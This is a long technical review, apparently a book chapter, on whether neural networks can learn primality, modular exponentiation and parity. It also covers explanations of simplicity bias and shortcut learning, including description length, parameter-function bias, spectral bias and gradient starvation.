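To run the Fermat test, a network must be able to compute a^n modulo n. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (Africa, Kapoor and Sorg, 2025) trained a small transformer on a version of this step. Given numbers a, b and c, the network had to output a^b modulo c, with a and b up to a million but c only up to 100. It trained for up to 3,000 rounds of 300,000 fresh examples.

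Accuracy depended heavily on how the training examples were sampled. The network reached 13 per cent when a and b were sampled uniformly, and 80 per cent when they were sampled uniformly on a logarithmic scale, which makes small numbers more common, even though the evaluation used uniformly sampled a and b.

The network learned a few moduli at a time. It learned eight small ones, including 2, 4, 10 and 12, within the first 100 rounds. Between rounds 1,725 and 1,750, its accuracy on 23, 46, 69 and 92 jumped together from 20 to 100 per cent. Its accuracy on the multiples of 31, 39 and 47 made similar jumps. Africa and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned something mathematically meaningful.

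Fermat's little theorem suggests what that might be. Modulo 23, the powers of any number repeat every 22 steps, so a^b depends only on a modulo 23 and b modulo 22. For 46, 69 and 92, the powers also repeat every 22 steps, apart from the first one or two. A network that has learned to reduce b modulo 22 has therefore learned much of what it needs for all four moduli. Africa and colleagues did not test this explanation.

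The network also did clearly better after 1,000 rounds when numbers were written in base 1000 or 999 than in base 1013 or 1279, which are both prime. The last symbol of a number in base 1000 gives its remainder modulo 2, 4, 5, 8 and every other divisor of 1000. In base 999, it gives the remainder modulo 3, 9, 27 and 37. In a prime base above 100, the last symbol doesn't directly give the remainder for any of these moduli, which may be why those runs did worse.

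This falls far short of computing powers for arbitrary moduli. Because powers repeat, a table with fewer than 340,000 entries could hold every answer for the moduli from 1 to 100, and the network saw about that many examples in a single round. All the moduli in the evaluation also appeared in training, so the 80 per cent figure does not measure performance on new moduli. In the Fermat test, the modulus is the number being tested, so it changes every time. A network that learns one family of moduli after another would need new training for almost every input, whereas repeated squaring works for all of them. Even the smallest Carmichael number, 561, is well above 100.

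### A learned rule that someone identified

Neither of these experiments established what rule the network was using, but *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning* (Lowry-Duda, 2025) did so for a related problem. Lowry-Duda trained small transformers to predict whether a number is squarefree and to compute the Möbius function μ(n). This function is 0 if n is divisible by the square of a prime, and otherwise 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. No known method for either task is much better than factoring n.

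A network that receives n in the usual form can learn to spot multiples of 4, 9 and 25. If it calls all remaining numbers squarefree, it is right about 97 per cent of the time, but this shortcut fails on numbers such as 49. To see whether a network could find anything deeper, Lowry-Duda hid this pattern by giving the network only the remainders of n modulo each of the first 100 primes. Those remainders determine every n in his range, which went up to 10^13, but none of them directly shows whether 4 divides n.

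The network soon reached 70.64 per cent accuracy on the squarefree task, compared with 60.79 for always answering "squarefree". To find out how, Lowry-Duda trained further networks on parts of the input. A network that received only the remainders modulo 2 and 3 reached 70.1 per cent. The network did no better than chance when it received remainders modulo the second hundred primes instead of the first. The network also failed to work out n modulo 4 from the full list of remainders, so it was apparently not combining them to reconstruct n.

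The explanation is elementary. A random number is squarefree with probability 6/π², or about 0.61, which is the product of 1 − 1/p² over all primes p. An odd number cannot be a multiple of 4, so its probability is 0.61 divided by 3/4, or 0.81. Half of all even numbers are multiples of 4, which cuts their probability to half of that, or 0.405. The best guess from this information alone is "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones, and its expected accuracy is

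0.5 × 0.8105 + 0.5 × 0.5948 ≈ 70.3%

Lowry-Duda calculates that using divisibility by the first 25 primes raises accuracy only to 70.34 per cent. His detailed results cover 20,000 numbers, for which chance variation is about 0.3 percentage points, so the trained network is hard to distinguish from a rule based on whether n is even.

The network predicted the Möbius function with about 51 per cent accuracy, all of it from the same source, and could not tell 1 from −1. Lowry-Duda remarks that mathematicians kept suggesting ways the network might compute μ(n), although it had only learned to predict μ(n). Similarly, a network that scores well on primality may not have learned a primality test, since many other rules correlate with being prime.

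### Whether primality is unlearnable in principle

Kolpakov and Rocke (2024) go further in *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution* and argue that no learning method could succeed. They claim that learning the primes up to N is equivalent to learning an algorithmically random sequence, which is one that no program much shorter than the sequence itself can print. The sequence has N bits, with a 1 in position k if k is prime and a 0 otherwise. Kolpakov and Rocke treat the primes as independent random draws, calculate how much information such draws would contain, and conclude that the sequence is almost certainly algorithmically random.

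The conclusion is false, because a short program prints the whole sequence. It tests each number from 1 to N by trial division and prints 1 if the number is prime and 0 if it isn't. Only N changes for a longer sequence, and writing N takes about log₂ N bits. When N is a million, the program needs 20 bits for N plus a few hundred characters of fixed code, while the sequence takes a million bits.

Kolpakov and Rocke partly concede this, saying that their independence assumption "does not seem to fully hold" because a machine can list the primes. They show that the primes up to 2^N can be described in at most about N bits, yet conclude that the primes are only "somewhat compressible". But the sequence for these primes is 2^N bits long, so their bound implies that it is extremely compressible.

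Their experimental evidence is weak as well. They trained XGBoost on the binary digits of numbers and measured the true positive rate, which is the share of primes that it recognises. *Neural Prime Sieves* (Kakkar, 2026) reports that this rate was only 2.2 per cent for 24-bit numbers. Even a method that had learned a good deal would probably have a low rate, because only about 6.4 per cent of 24-bit numbers are prime. Ruling out multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7 raises the chance that a remaining number is prime to 28 per cent, and the chance passes one half only after ruling out every prime factor up to about 70. A classifier that answers "prime" only when that is more likely than not could therefore know divisibility by every prime below 60 perfectly and still recognise no primes. Singhal and colleagues used balanced classes, which avoid this problem.

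Kolpakov and Rocke also cite earlier experiments by Yang-Hui He. In *Deep-Learning the Landscape* (2017), he tested whether a network could produce the n-th prime when given n. The network got 5 of the first 5,000 right. This task is harder than testing a single number for primality, because it involves counting all the primes before the n-th.

Kakkar repeats the claim that networks cannot learn primality but makes an exception for special families of primes, such as the Sophie Germain primes, the primes p for which 2p + 1 is also prime. The exception undermines the claim, because identifying these primes requires determining whether 2p + 1 is prime. Kakkar's network received the remainders of p modulo small numbers. Near 5 × 10^8 it could discard between 62 and 88 per cent of the candidates, depending on the family, and near 10^10 it still recognised more than 95 per cent of the members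 of five of the seven families. The network can do this because remainders show when a number such as 2p + 1 has a small factor. They would help to rule out ordinary composites in the same way.

### The shortest network that fits the data

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) prove a theorem that suggests the opposite of Kolpakov and Rocke's conclusion. In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, they show that if a short program generated the labels, the network with the shortest description that fits enough random examples will be right on most new inputs. Their leading example is primality, which their program tests by multiplying every pair of numbers from 2 to x and checking whether any product equals x.

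The proof has three steps:

1. Chatterjee and Sudijono show how to translate any program in a simple language into a network. A loop becomes a block of layers repeated many times. Their notation allows "repeat this block k times", so the description of the network stays short.
2. They count the networks. With a finite set of symbols, at most e^(cs) networks have a description of length s or less, where c is a constant.
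3. They compare this count with the chance of a lucky fit. A network that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn). Once εn is well above cs, probably no short network with an error rate of ε or more fits all the examples.

The shortest network that fits is no longer than the translated program, so it is probably accurate. For numbers up to N, the bound on its error is proportional to ln N / n, where n is the number of training examples. Always answering "composite" is wrong with probability of about 1/ln N, so the bound is useful only when n is much larger than (ln N)². The formula also contains the cube of the program's length (11 statements) and the square of its number of variables (9). So for numbers up to a billion, the bound improves on "always composite" only beyond about 90 million examples, even if the unspecified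 constant in the theorem is as low as 1.

The theorem does not cover gradient descent. Chatterjee and Sudijono assume that someone has found the shortest network, and they give no practical way to find it. The network they translate from the program would also be impossible to build at any useful size. Each loop becomes a block repeated more than N² times, and the program has one loop inside another, so the network needs over 100 million layers for numbers up to 100. Such a slow method can count as simple because description length measures the number of symbols, not the running time.

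Singhal and colleagues apply a similar counting argument to programs instead of networks. If a program of L characters generates the labels, and one finds the shortest program that fits m examples, its error is at most

(L × ln 128 + ln(2L²/δ)) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ, where 128 is the number of available characters. Their figures for primality correspond to a program of about 150 characters. With 100,000 examples, the formula guarantees an accuracy of at least 99.2 per cent. The 75-million-parameter transformer fitted the same number of examples and scored 59.9.

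The counting argument also suggests that the network learned a function with a long description. A function that is wrong on 40 per cent of inputs fits 100,000 random examples with probability 0.6^100,000, or about 2^(−74,000). Fewer than 2^74,000 functions have a description shorter than 74,000 bits, so a function that is this inaccurate but still fits every example almost certainly needs about 74,000 bits or more, which is roughly three quarters of a bit per training label. The 150-character program, which is correct, takes about 1,050 bits, so gradient descent found a function whose description is at least seventy times as long.

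## Why the simpler solution is usually learned first

The transformers trained on 100-digit numbers learned functions far longer than a primality test, so gradient descent does not always find the shortest program that fits the data. On many other tasks, though, networks learn a simple-looking rule early and miss a better one. Which rule they learn depends partly on the data and partly on the learner's bias.

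If the two solutions agree on every training input, they fit the data equally well, and only the learner's bias determines which one it learns. The stronger solution has a slightly lower loss when they disagree on a few inputs, but there is then a tradeoff between keeping the rule simple and avoiding a few errors.

### What a more complex rule has to save

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put numbers on this trade-off by treating learning as compression. Imagine that two people have the same N inputs, and one wants to send the other the correct labels in as few bits as possible. She can send a rule that predicts the labels, followed by whatever corrections the rule needs. The total cost in bits is

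L(p) + the sum over all N examples of −log₂ p(y | x)

Here L(p) is the description length of the rule p, and p(y | x) is the probability the rule gives to the correct label y for the input x. Encoding a label takes 10 bits if the rule gives it probability 1/1,024, 1 bit if the probability is 1/2, and no bits if it is 1.

The cost of the rule is fixed, while the cost of the corrections grows with N. A simple rule that makes some errors is therefore cheaper for small N, and a complex, more accurate rule becomes cheaper once

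N > (extra bits needed to describe the complex rule) / (bits it saves per example)

Suppose that a primality test stronger than the Fermat test takes 500 more bits to describe, or about 70 characters of program, and saves 10 bits on each Carmichael number. The savings equal the added length after 50 Carmichael numbers. Among numbers below a billion that pass the Fermat test for every base, about 1.27 in 100,000 are Carmichael numbers and the rest are primes, so the learner would need about 50 / 0.0000127 ≈ 3.9 million passing numbers. A random sample would have to contain about 77 million numbers to include that many passing ones. Carmichael numbers are far rarer in the range up to 10^18, where the learner would need about 900 billion passing numbers.

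The saving of 10 bits is an assumption. A rule based on the Fermat test could assign every passing number the correct small probability of being composite. It would lose about 17.7 bits per Carmichael number, counting the tiny loss on each prime, which would lower the threshold to about 2.2 million passing numbers. Memorising the exceptions would not take fewer bits, because writing down a number below a billion takes up to 30 bits.

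Marty and colleagues propose that trained networks behave roughly like a learner that minimises this total description length. If so, a network should switch features as its training set grows. They tested this on pictures of coloured handwritten digits, which the network had to classify as below 5 or as 5 and above. In one version, the digit's shape always predicted the label correctly, and its colour did so 75 per cent of the time. With colour alone, encoding the labels still takes about 0.81 bits per picture, so as the training set grows, the bits saved by using shape soon exceed the extra bits needed to describe it.

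In one experiment, small networks were trained from scratch on subsets of many sizes. Shuffling one feature among the evaluation pictures and measuring how far accuracy fell showed which feature a network used. Networks trained on little data relied on colour, while those trained on more data relied on shape.

More data can also lead a network away from the rule its developer wants. In another version of the experiment, shape predicted the correct label only 85 per cent of the time, and the right-hand column of pixels held one of 100 random patterns. Each pattern indicated which of two colour codes applied to the picture, so a network that memorised all the patterns could use colour to get every label right. Networks relied on shape when trained on intermediate amounts of data, but switched to the patterns once they had enough. A network that relies on memorised patterns would fail on pictures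 with new ones.

To predict where the changes would occur, Marty and colleagues needed a value of L(p) for each feature. No general method can compute the shortest description of a rule, so they used prequential coding instead. They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and added up the extra loss on new examples before the network had learned that feature. A feature that takes many examples to learn therefore counts as complex. Across all variations in noise and in the number of patterns, the predicted and observed sizes correlated at 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, because each of its candidate rules uses a single kind of feature, but the networks changed gradually.

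This is good evidence for the trade-off, although it comes from one small architecture and simple pictures. The theory predicts how a network will choose between two features from how quickly the same kind of network learns each one alone, but it doesn't explain why colour is quick to learn. It also gives no reason to expect that a network needs only 500 extra bits for a stronger primality test. If a network cannot learn the test from any feasible amount of data, by this measure the test's description is too long for the network ever to switch to it.

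### How strong the preference can be

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data sets in which they knew exactly how simple each feature was. In one, every example was a list of 50 numbers. The sign of one number gave the label, so a single cut separated the two classes. Each of the other 49 numbers also determined the label, but its values fell into five bands that alternated between the classes, so separating them took four cuts. The researchers then rotated the data at random so that no feature lined up with a single input.

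Shah and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and all of them used only the simplest of the 50 features. Using all 50 would have made the networks much harder to fool with small changes to the input. Shuffling the simplest feature among the examples reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the others had no effect, even on the networks' confidence. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. Without the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100 per cent accuracy using the complex features, so the networks could represent and learn them.

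Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in pictures that joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had only the photographs. They also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. When such a network is trained on d-dimensional data, its weights on the simple feature become roughly √d times as large as those on a three-band feature.

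In these data sets, the simple and complex rules use different features of the input. But the Fermat and Miller–Rabin tests take the same number as input and share most of their steps, so a network that had learned one might have less to learn to perform the other. The experiments show how completely a network can ignore a second feature, but they don't show how it would treat a small extension of a rule it has already learned.

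### Simple functions take up more room

One explanation of simplicity bias concerns networks before training. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and simple functions correspond to more settings than complex ones. A network with one input bit x shows the effect. It outputs 1 if w × x + b is positive and 0 otherwise, with w and b drawn from the standard normal distribution. Four functions are possible:

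| Function | Output for x = 0 | Output for x = 1 | Share of weight settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/8 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
| Copy the input | 0 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Reverse the input | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |

The two constant functions are three times as common as the others because b contributes to both outputs, which therefore tend to have the same sign.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) proposed in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that this uneven division is a reason why networks do well on new data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured it in deeper networks in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They drew random weights for ten-layer networks 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. With five input bits, there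 are about 4.3 billion possible functions. If all were equally likely, 100 million draws would have only about a 1 in 43 chance of producing a given function. Simple functions turned up far more often than that.

Simplicity bias depends on how large the initial weights are, so networks set up in the usual ways have it, but not all networks do. When Mingard and colleagues drew the weights from a much wider distribution, the preference for simple functions became too weak to offset the far greater number of complex ones, and most draws produced complex functions.

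This explanation fits with the description-length account. If a function takes up a share 2^(−L) of the weight settings, it can be described in about L bits. A rule that needs 500 more bits would take up a share 2^500 times smaller. Training could then favour simple functions just by ending at a roughly random setting among those that fit the data.

If that is right, a different way of searching should give similar results. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) reviews two relevant experiments. Chiang and colleagues trained networks with several optimisers that do not use gradients and reached accuracies on new data comparable to those of stochastic gradient descent. Geiping and colleagues kept gradients but used the whole training set at every step. Their image network reached 95.67 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, which matched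 a well-tuned run with random batches. Good performance on new data therefore does not seem to depend on anything specific to stochastic gradient descent. But accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't show whether the different optimisers learned the same shortcuts.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the network's activation function instead of the optimiser. An activation function is the simple nonlinear function that a network applies between layers. The usual choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Teney and colleagues defined a new activation function by about 50 adjustable points. An outer training loop adjusted these points, while an inner loop repeatedly trained new networks with the resulting function.

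One experiment used this method on images that combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, both of which predicted the label during training. ReLU networks used only the digit, and their accuracy was at chance, 10 per cent, when only the photograph was informative. Changing the activation function was enough to shift networks towards using the photograph.

This result gives limited support to the view that the architecture helps determine what is simple. The outer loop used pictures in which only the photograph predicted the label, so it had access to inputs on which the digit and the photograph disagreed, and the networks were never trained on such inputs. With enough training, the networks also went back to relying mainly on the digits, so the path of training evidently matters too.

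Arithmetic tasks show even more clearly that simplicity depends on a network's building blocks. For addition modulo a fixed number, Teney and colleagues' method found activation functions that look like sine waves, which repeat as remainders do. On addition modulo 27, networks with such a function learned about ten times as fast as networks with ReLU. Across 22 arithmetic and similar tasks, networks with a single activation function designed for all of them averaged 61.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 19.9 per cent for ReLU. The Fermat test consists mainly of modular arithmetic, so it may be complex for a standard network for reasons that have little to do with the length of the program.

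### Smooth parts are fitted first

A different explanation concerns the order in which training removes errors. In a very wide network with the squared loss, one can split the error into separate patterns, each of which shrinks at its own rate. After t steps, the remaining fraction of pattern k is

(1 − τλ_k)^t

where τ is the learning rate and λ_k measures how strongly the network responds to that pattern. Take a learning rate of 0.1 and two patterns with λ equal to 1 and 0.01. After 100 steps, less than 0.003 per cent of the first remains, compared with about 90 per cent of the second.

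Patterns with a large λ tend to be smooth, or low in frequency, meaning the output changes slowly as the input changes. Lai and Jin cite Rahaman and colleagues, who found that networks learn low-frequency parts of a function early in training, and Kalimeris and colleagues, who found that a linear classifier explains most of a network's early improvement. When the inputs are bits, a function's degree plays a similar role. The degree is the largest number of bits that the function combines in a way that cannot be broken into smaller groups. Whether a binary number is even depends on one bit, so that function has degree 1, while the parity of 100 bits has degree 100.

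A network learns some rules faster than others, so it can learn a simple rule first and still learn a complex one later, but only while some training error remains.

In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), Şirin, Hou and colleagues studied tasks in which fine detail matters, such as classifying tissue samples, textiles and types of ground. They split each picture into frequency components, from slow changes in brightness, such as shading, at the low end to fine texture at the high end. Networks relied mostly on a few of the lowest-frequency components. When they removed these components from both the training and the evaluation pictures and trained new networks, accuracy rose by up to 10 per cent on pictures from the same source and by up to 40 per cent on pictures with added fog. On CIFAR-10, where the shapes of objects matter more, it rose by only 0.6 per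 cent.

A network that was already using all the available information well would not have improved when it lost some. The study therefore shows that networks trained on real pictures can rely on an easy feature over a more useful one. It is weaker evidence that smoothness is the reason, because frequency here describes the components of a picture, whereas the theory concerns how fast the network's output changes as its input changes. Low-frequency components also make up most of the variation in a typical picture, so their values are larger and produce steeper slopes, which may be why the networks relied on them.

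The preference for low frequencies also depends on the model's design. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of the forecasting model Chronos-Bolt. The version that read its data in blocks of 16 values did badly on fast oscillations, while the version that read one value at a time could capture them better.

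### A fitted feature removes the gradient for others

Gradient starvation is a more direct way for a shortcut to stop a network from learning other features. It occurs with the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, which is −ln p when the network gives the correct label probability p. With two classes, the slope of this loss with respect to the network's output has size 1 − p. The slope is therefore 0.5 for an example on which the network is undecided, but only 0.01 for one it gets right with 99 per cent confidence. Once a shortcut lets the network classify an example correctly with high confidence, that example hardly changes the weights, even if it contains other useful features.

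Suppose we return to the two-weight model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and train it with the cross-entropy loss, starting both weights at zero. For one class x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 1, and for the other they are −3 and −1. Either input alone can separate the classes. With x₂ alone, w₂ must grow to about 4.6 before the model is 99 per cent confident. With both inputs, w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂, and the model reaches the same confidence when w₂ is about 0.46.

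The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how a feature present in every example of a class slows the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in an idealised wide network with two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked.

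They also showed it in a network with 500 hidden units trained to separate two groups of points in a plane. When the groups overlapped slightly in the horizontal direction, the network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. After a small shift opened a narrow gap between the groups, it used only the horizontal coordinate and drew a line very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

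If overconfidence is the cause, limiting it should help. Pezeshki and colleagues penalised the square of the network's outputs, which keeps p away from 1 and so preserves the gradient. They tried this on an earlier version of the coloured-digit task, in which colour matched the label in 90 per cent of one part of the training data, 80 per cent of the other, and only 10 per cent of the evaluation data.

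| Network | Accuracy when the colours are mostly reversed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.7% |
| With the penalty on large outputs | 68.4% |
| Trained on grey pictures | 73.0% |

The network with the penalty had still learned the colour rule. On pictures with colour but no digit, it scored 9.4 per cent, the same as the ordinary network. But it had also learned shape, which usually outweighed colour when the two disagreed.

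Pezeshki and colleagues caution that, for these figures, they chose every method's settings with access to the evaluation data. The task also has noisy labels, so in training shape predicts the label correctly only 75 per cent of the time, whereas colour does so about 85 per cent of the time if the two parts are equally large. Following colour therefore works best on the training data. The experiment shows that a penalty can make a network use a weaker feature, but not that relying on colour was a poor solution.

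Starvation affects only examples that the shortcut gets right. On a Carmichael number with the label "composite", a network that confidently applied the Fermat test would give the correct label a probability near zero, so the slope for that example would be close to its maximum. But with random numbers below a billion and 1,000 examples per batch, such an example would appear only about once every 1,500 steps, and all the other examples would support the Fermat test.

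### Easy features and accurate ones

A network can learn a simple feature instead of a complex one even when the complex one is clearly more accurate. Shah and colleagues made their simplest feature uninformative in a tenth of the examples, which limited any rule based on it to 95 per cent accuracy. The other 49 features, now with seven bands each, still determined every label. Networks with one or two hidden layers were between 94.0 and 94.9 per cent accurate on new examples and made no use of the bands. A search over four training settings, including the learning rate, did not help.

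The same networks got between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent of the training examples right. They must have fitted many of the uninformative examples one by one, although a general rule covered all of them. So even common disagreement inputs in the training data don't guarantee that a network will learn the stronger solution.

This seems to contradict the description-length account, because Shah and colleagues used enough data for a network to learn the bands when the simple feature was absent. But under that account, a network may need more data to switch to the bands when the simple feature is present. Suppose a network needs n examples to learn the bands alone. The description of the bands could then be up to about n bits long by Marty and colleagues' measure. The noisy simple feature leaves only 0.1 bits per example to encode, so the switch might need up to 10n examples. Training the same networks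 on ten times as much data would test the account.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann et al., 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, from its availability, which is how readily a network extracts and uses it. Experiments on artificial data that varied the two independently showed that a network can rely on a more available feature over a more predictive one. Standard image models also relied on irrelevant features more than the statistics of the data justify.

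Their theory implies that a ReLU network with one hidden layer inevitably has such a bias, while a linear model does not. The linear model above relied more on the larger input, but this is compatible with the theory because its two inputs agreed on every example, so the data did not determine how much the model should rely on each. When features sometimes disagree, the linear model with the lowest squared loss is unique, and rescaling a feature does not change that model's predictions.

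Availability is hard to measure on its own in a real data set. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose when the shortcut matched the label more often, so the measurement partly reflects predictivity. When a data set contained several shortcuts, the measurement also could not detect one that the network learned later than another. These problems limit its use for predicting which shortcuts a network will learn.

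### Where the explanations differ

Each explanation suggests a different way to weaken the preference for the simple rule, and each has some success to its credit:

| Explanation | What should weaken the preference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple functions take up more room | A different architecture | A new activation function shifted networks from digits to photographs, though long training reversed much of the shift |
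| Smooth parts are fitted first | Removing the smooth parts of the input | Accuracy on texture tasks rose by up to 10 per cent |
| Gradient starvation | A penalty on confident outputs | Accuracy with mostly reversed colours rose from 23.7 to 68.4 per cent |
| Description length | More training examples | Networks moved from colour to shape at about the predicted size |

These results are compatible, and several causes may well operate at once. Experiments would separate them best where their predictions conflict. If the main cause is how weight space is divided between solutions, optimisers that don't use gradients should learn the same shortcuts as gradient descent. If the main cause is gradient starvation, they need not, because they don't depend on the slope of the loss. Comparing the two kinds of optimiser on Shah and colleagues' data would therefore distinguish these causes better than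 comparing their accuracy on ordinary pictures.

The explanations also differ on the effects of data and training time. In the description-length account, the number of different examples matters, and repeating the same ones adds nothing. If a network just fits smooth parts first, longer training on the same examples should let it fit the complex parts too, as long as some error remains. Starvation makes that slow, because examples the network already predicts confidently contribute little to the gradient. In both the two-group experiment and the one with new activation functions, the network did not learn the complex feature even with longer training. But the simple feature was sufficient in both cases, so there was little error left to correct, and neither result is enough to tell which explanation is right.

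### What counts as simple

Researchers use "simple" for several properties. Shah and colleagues measure simplicity by the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, call a network simple if its output depends on only a few directions in the input space. They found that networks trained on two sets of real photographs were simple in this sense. Valle-Pérez and colleagues use several measures for functions of bits, including the length of the shortest logical expression of a standard type and the share of single-bit changes that alter the output.

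These measures can give opposite verdicts on the same function. Parity is a good example:

| Measure | Verdict on parity |
|---|---|
| Length of a computer program | Very simple: count the ones and check whether the count is odd |
| Number of input directions that matter | As simple as possible: the sum of the bits is enough |
| Share of single-bit changes that alter the output | As complex as possible: every change does |
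| Length of a logical expression (an "or" of "and" terms) | As complex as possible: 64 terms for 7 bits |
| Examples a network needs to learn it | Very complex for 100 bits: transformers stayed near 50 per cent |

The claim that networks prefer simple functions means little without a specific measure of simplicity. Parity is hard for networks to learn even though a short program can compute it, so program length doesn't reflect that difficulty. Measures based on how often flipping one input bit changes the output do.

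Even closely related measures of simplicity bias can give different results on large models. Chang and colleagues studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. They replaced the activation functions in one version with smoother ones, which should strengthen simplicity bias. One measure, adapted from Teney and colleagues' work, tracks how much the output varies along a line between two pictures. It stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. The other, the ratio of the model's sensitivity to low frequencies to its sensitivity to high frequencies, rose steadily from 1.59 to 2.42. Chang and colleagues argue that the first measure doesn't separate complexity from scale, because a simple function with large outputs also varies a lot. In a larger version of CLIP, however, their own ratio fell at one step before rising again.

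In the experiments, models with a stronger simplicity bias tended to be more accurate on pictures from unfamiliar sources, but those with a weaker bias made fewer errors on pictures deliberately altered to cause them.

Whether the Fermat test is simpler than its stronger relatives depends heavily on how simplicity is measured. Below a billion, the Fermat test with every base is wrong on only 646 numbers. Correcting those outputs changes the function's average sensitivity to single-bit changes by at most about one part in a million and hardly affects its frequencies. A bias towards smooth functions would therefore work against the Fermat test and the stronger tests about equally, so it would not lead a model to learn the Fermat test first.

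Program length is even less helpful if running time is unlimited. In a language without a built-in function for modular powers, trial division takes fewer lines than the Fermat test and is always right, so a learner that looked only for short programs would have no reason to use the Fermat test. The Fermat test becomes useful when the number of steps is limited, for example by a network's fixed depth, which rules out trial division for large numbers. Among fast procedures, the Fermat test is shorter than Miller–Rabin. But predicting which of the two a network learns first would require comparing the shares of weight settings that compute each test within that depth, or the numbers of examples a network needs to learn them, and nobody appears to have measured either.

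## Solutions a network can hold but gradient descent may not find

A preference for simple functions is one reason a network may miss a stronger solution. Another is that the stronger solution, however short, may have almost no effect on the gradient. The standard example is sparse parity, in which the label depends only on whether k secret bits, out of the n input bits, contain an odd number of ones. A short program or a small network can compute this label.

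### No partial credit

If we write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, the label y is the product of the secret bits, because each −1 flips the sign.

The correlation between two parity rules is the average of their product over all inputs. Suppose the secret bits are 1, 2 and 3, and a guess uses bits 1, 2 and 4. The product of the two rules is

(x₁x₂x₃) × (x₁x₂x₄) = x₃x₄

because x₁² and x₂² are both 1. If all inputs are equally likely, x₃x₄ is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so the correlation is zero. Every wrong guess leaves some bits over in this way. A guess with nine of ten secret bits right therefore matches the labels exactly half the time, just like a guess with none right.

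The gradient has the same problem. For the squared loss, the slope for a weight w is

dL/dw = −2 × the average of (y − f_w(x)) × g(x)

where g(x) is the rate at which the output on x changes with w. The secret bits affect this slope only through the average of y × g(x), which is the correlation between the target and g. Different parities are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular directions. If g has a mean square of 1, its squared correlations with all N possible targets therefore add up to at most 1, and their average is at most 1/N.

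With 10 secret bits among 100, N is about 1.7 × 10^13, so a typical correlation is at most 1/√N, or about one four-millionth. The average over a batch of B random examples varies by about 1/√B by chance, so the useful part of a typical weight's slope would stand out only in a batch of trillions of examples.

A different kind of algorithm finds the secret bits easily. Going back to zeros and ones, let s_i be 1 if bit i is secret and 0 if it is not. Each labelled example is then a linear equation. With three bits, the inputs 110, 011 and 111 with labels 1, 1 and 0 give

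s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 (mod 2)

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. This method needs only a number of examples proportional to n, as Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*.

In the experiments by Singhal and colleagues, GPT-5 found ten secret bits among 100 by solving such a system. Their 75-million-parameter transformer fitted 99.8 per cent of its 100,000 training examples on the same task but scored 50.7 per cent on new ones.

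### Learning from averages

The statistical-query model, which Kearns introduced in the 1990s, describes learners that receive only averages over the data, never individual examples. As *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) defines it, the learner chooses a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 in each round and receives a number within a tolerance τ of the function's true average.

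A slope is also an average of some function of x and y. Gradient descent uses only an approximate value of the slope, because each batch is a random sample and the computer rounds its results. The tolerance represents these errors.

One query reveals very little about a parity. A query's squared correlations with all the possible parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ with it. For all the others, a response that ignores the labels is within the tolerance. With τ = 0.001, each query separates at most a million sets of bits from the rest, so checking 1.7 × 10^13 sets takes about 17 million queries. If the secret set can be any subset of the 100 bits, it takes about 10^24 queries.

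These bounds do not necessarily apply to ordinary training. As Shoshani and Shamir note, the model allows worst-case errors in each response. The errors in a real batch are random.

Singhal and colleagues therefore analyse a form of gradient descent with rounding built in. At each step it takes B fresh examples, calculates each example's slope for a single weight, rounds every slope to b bits, and moves that weight according to the average. Suppose that after T steps this procedure has an error of at most 1/4 with probability at least 5/6, whichever k bits are secret. Their Proposition 1 states that the number of fresh examples, T × B, must then be at least a constant times

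√N / 2^b

Leaving out the constant, the formula gives these values for 100 input bits:

| Precision of each slope | 10 secret bits | 50 secret bits |
|---|---|---|
| Before the precision factor | 4.2 million | 3.2 × 10^14 |
| 8 bits | 16,000 | 1.2 × 10^12 |
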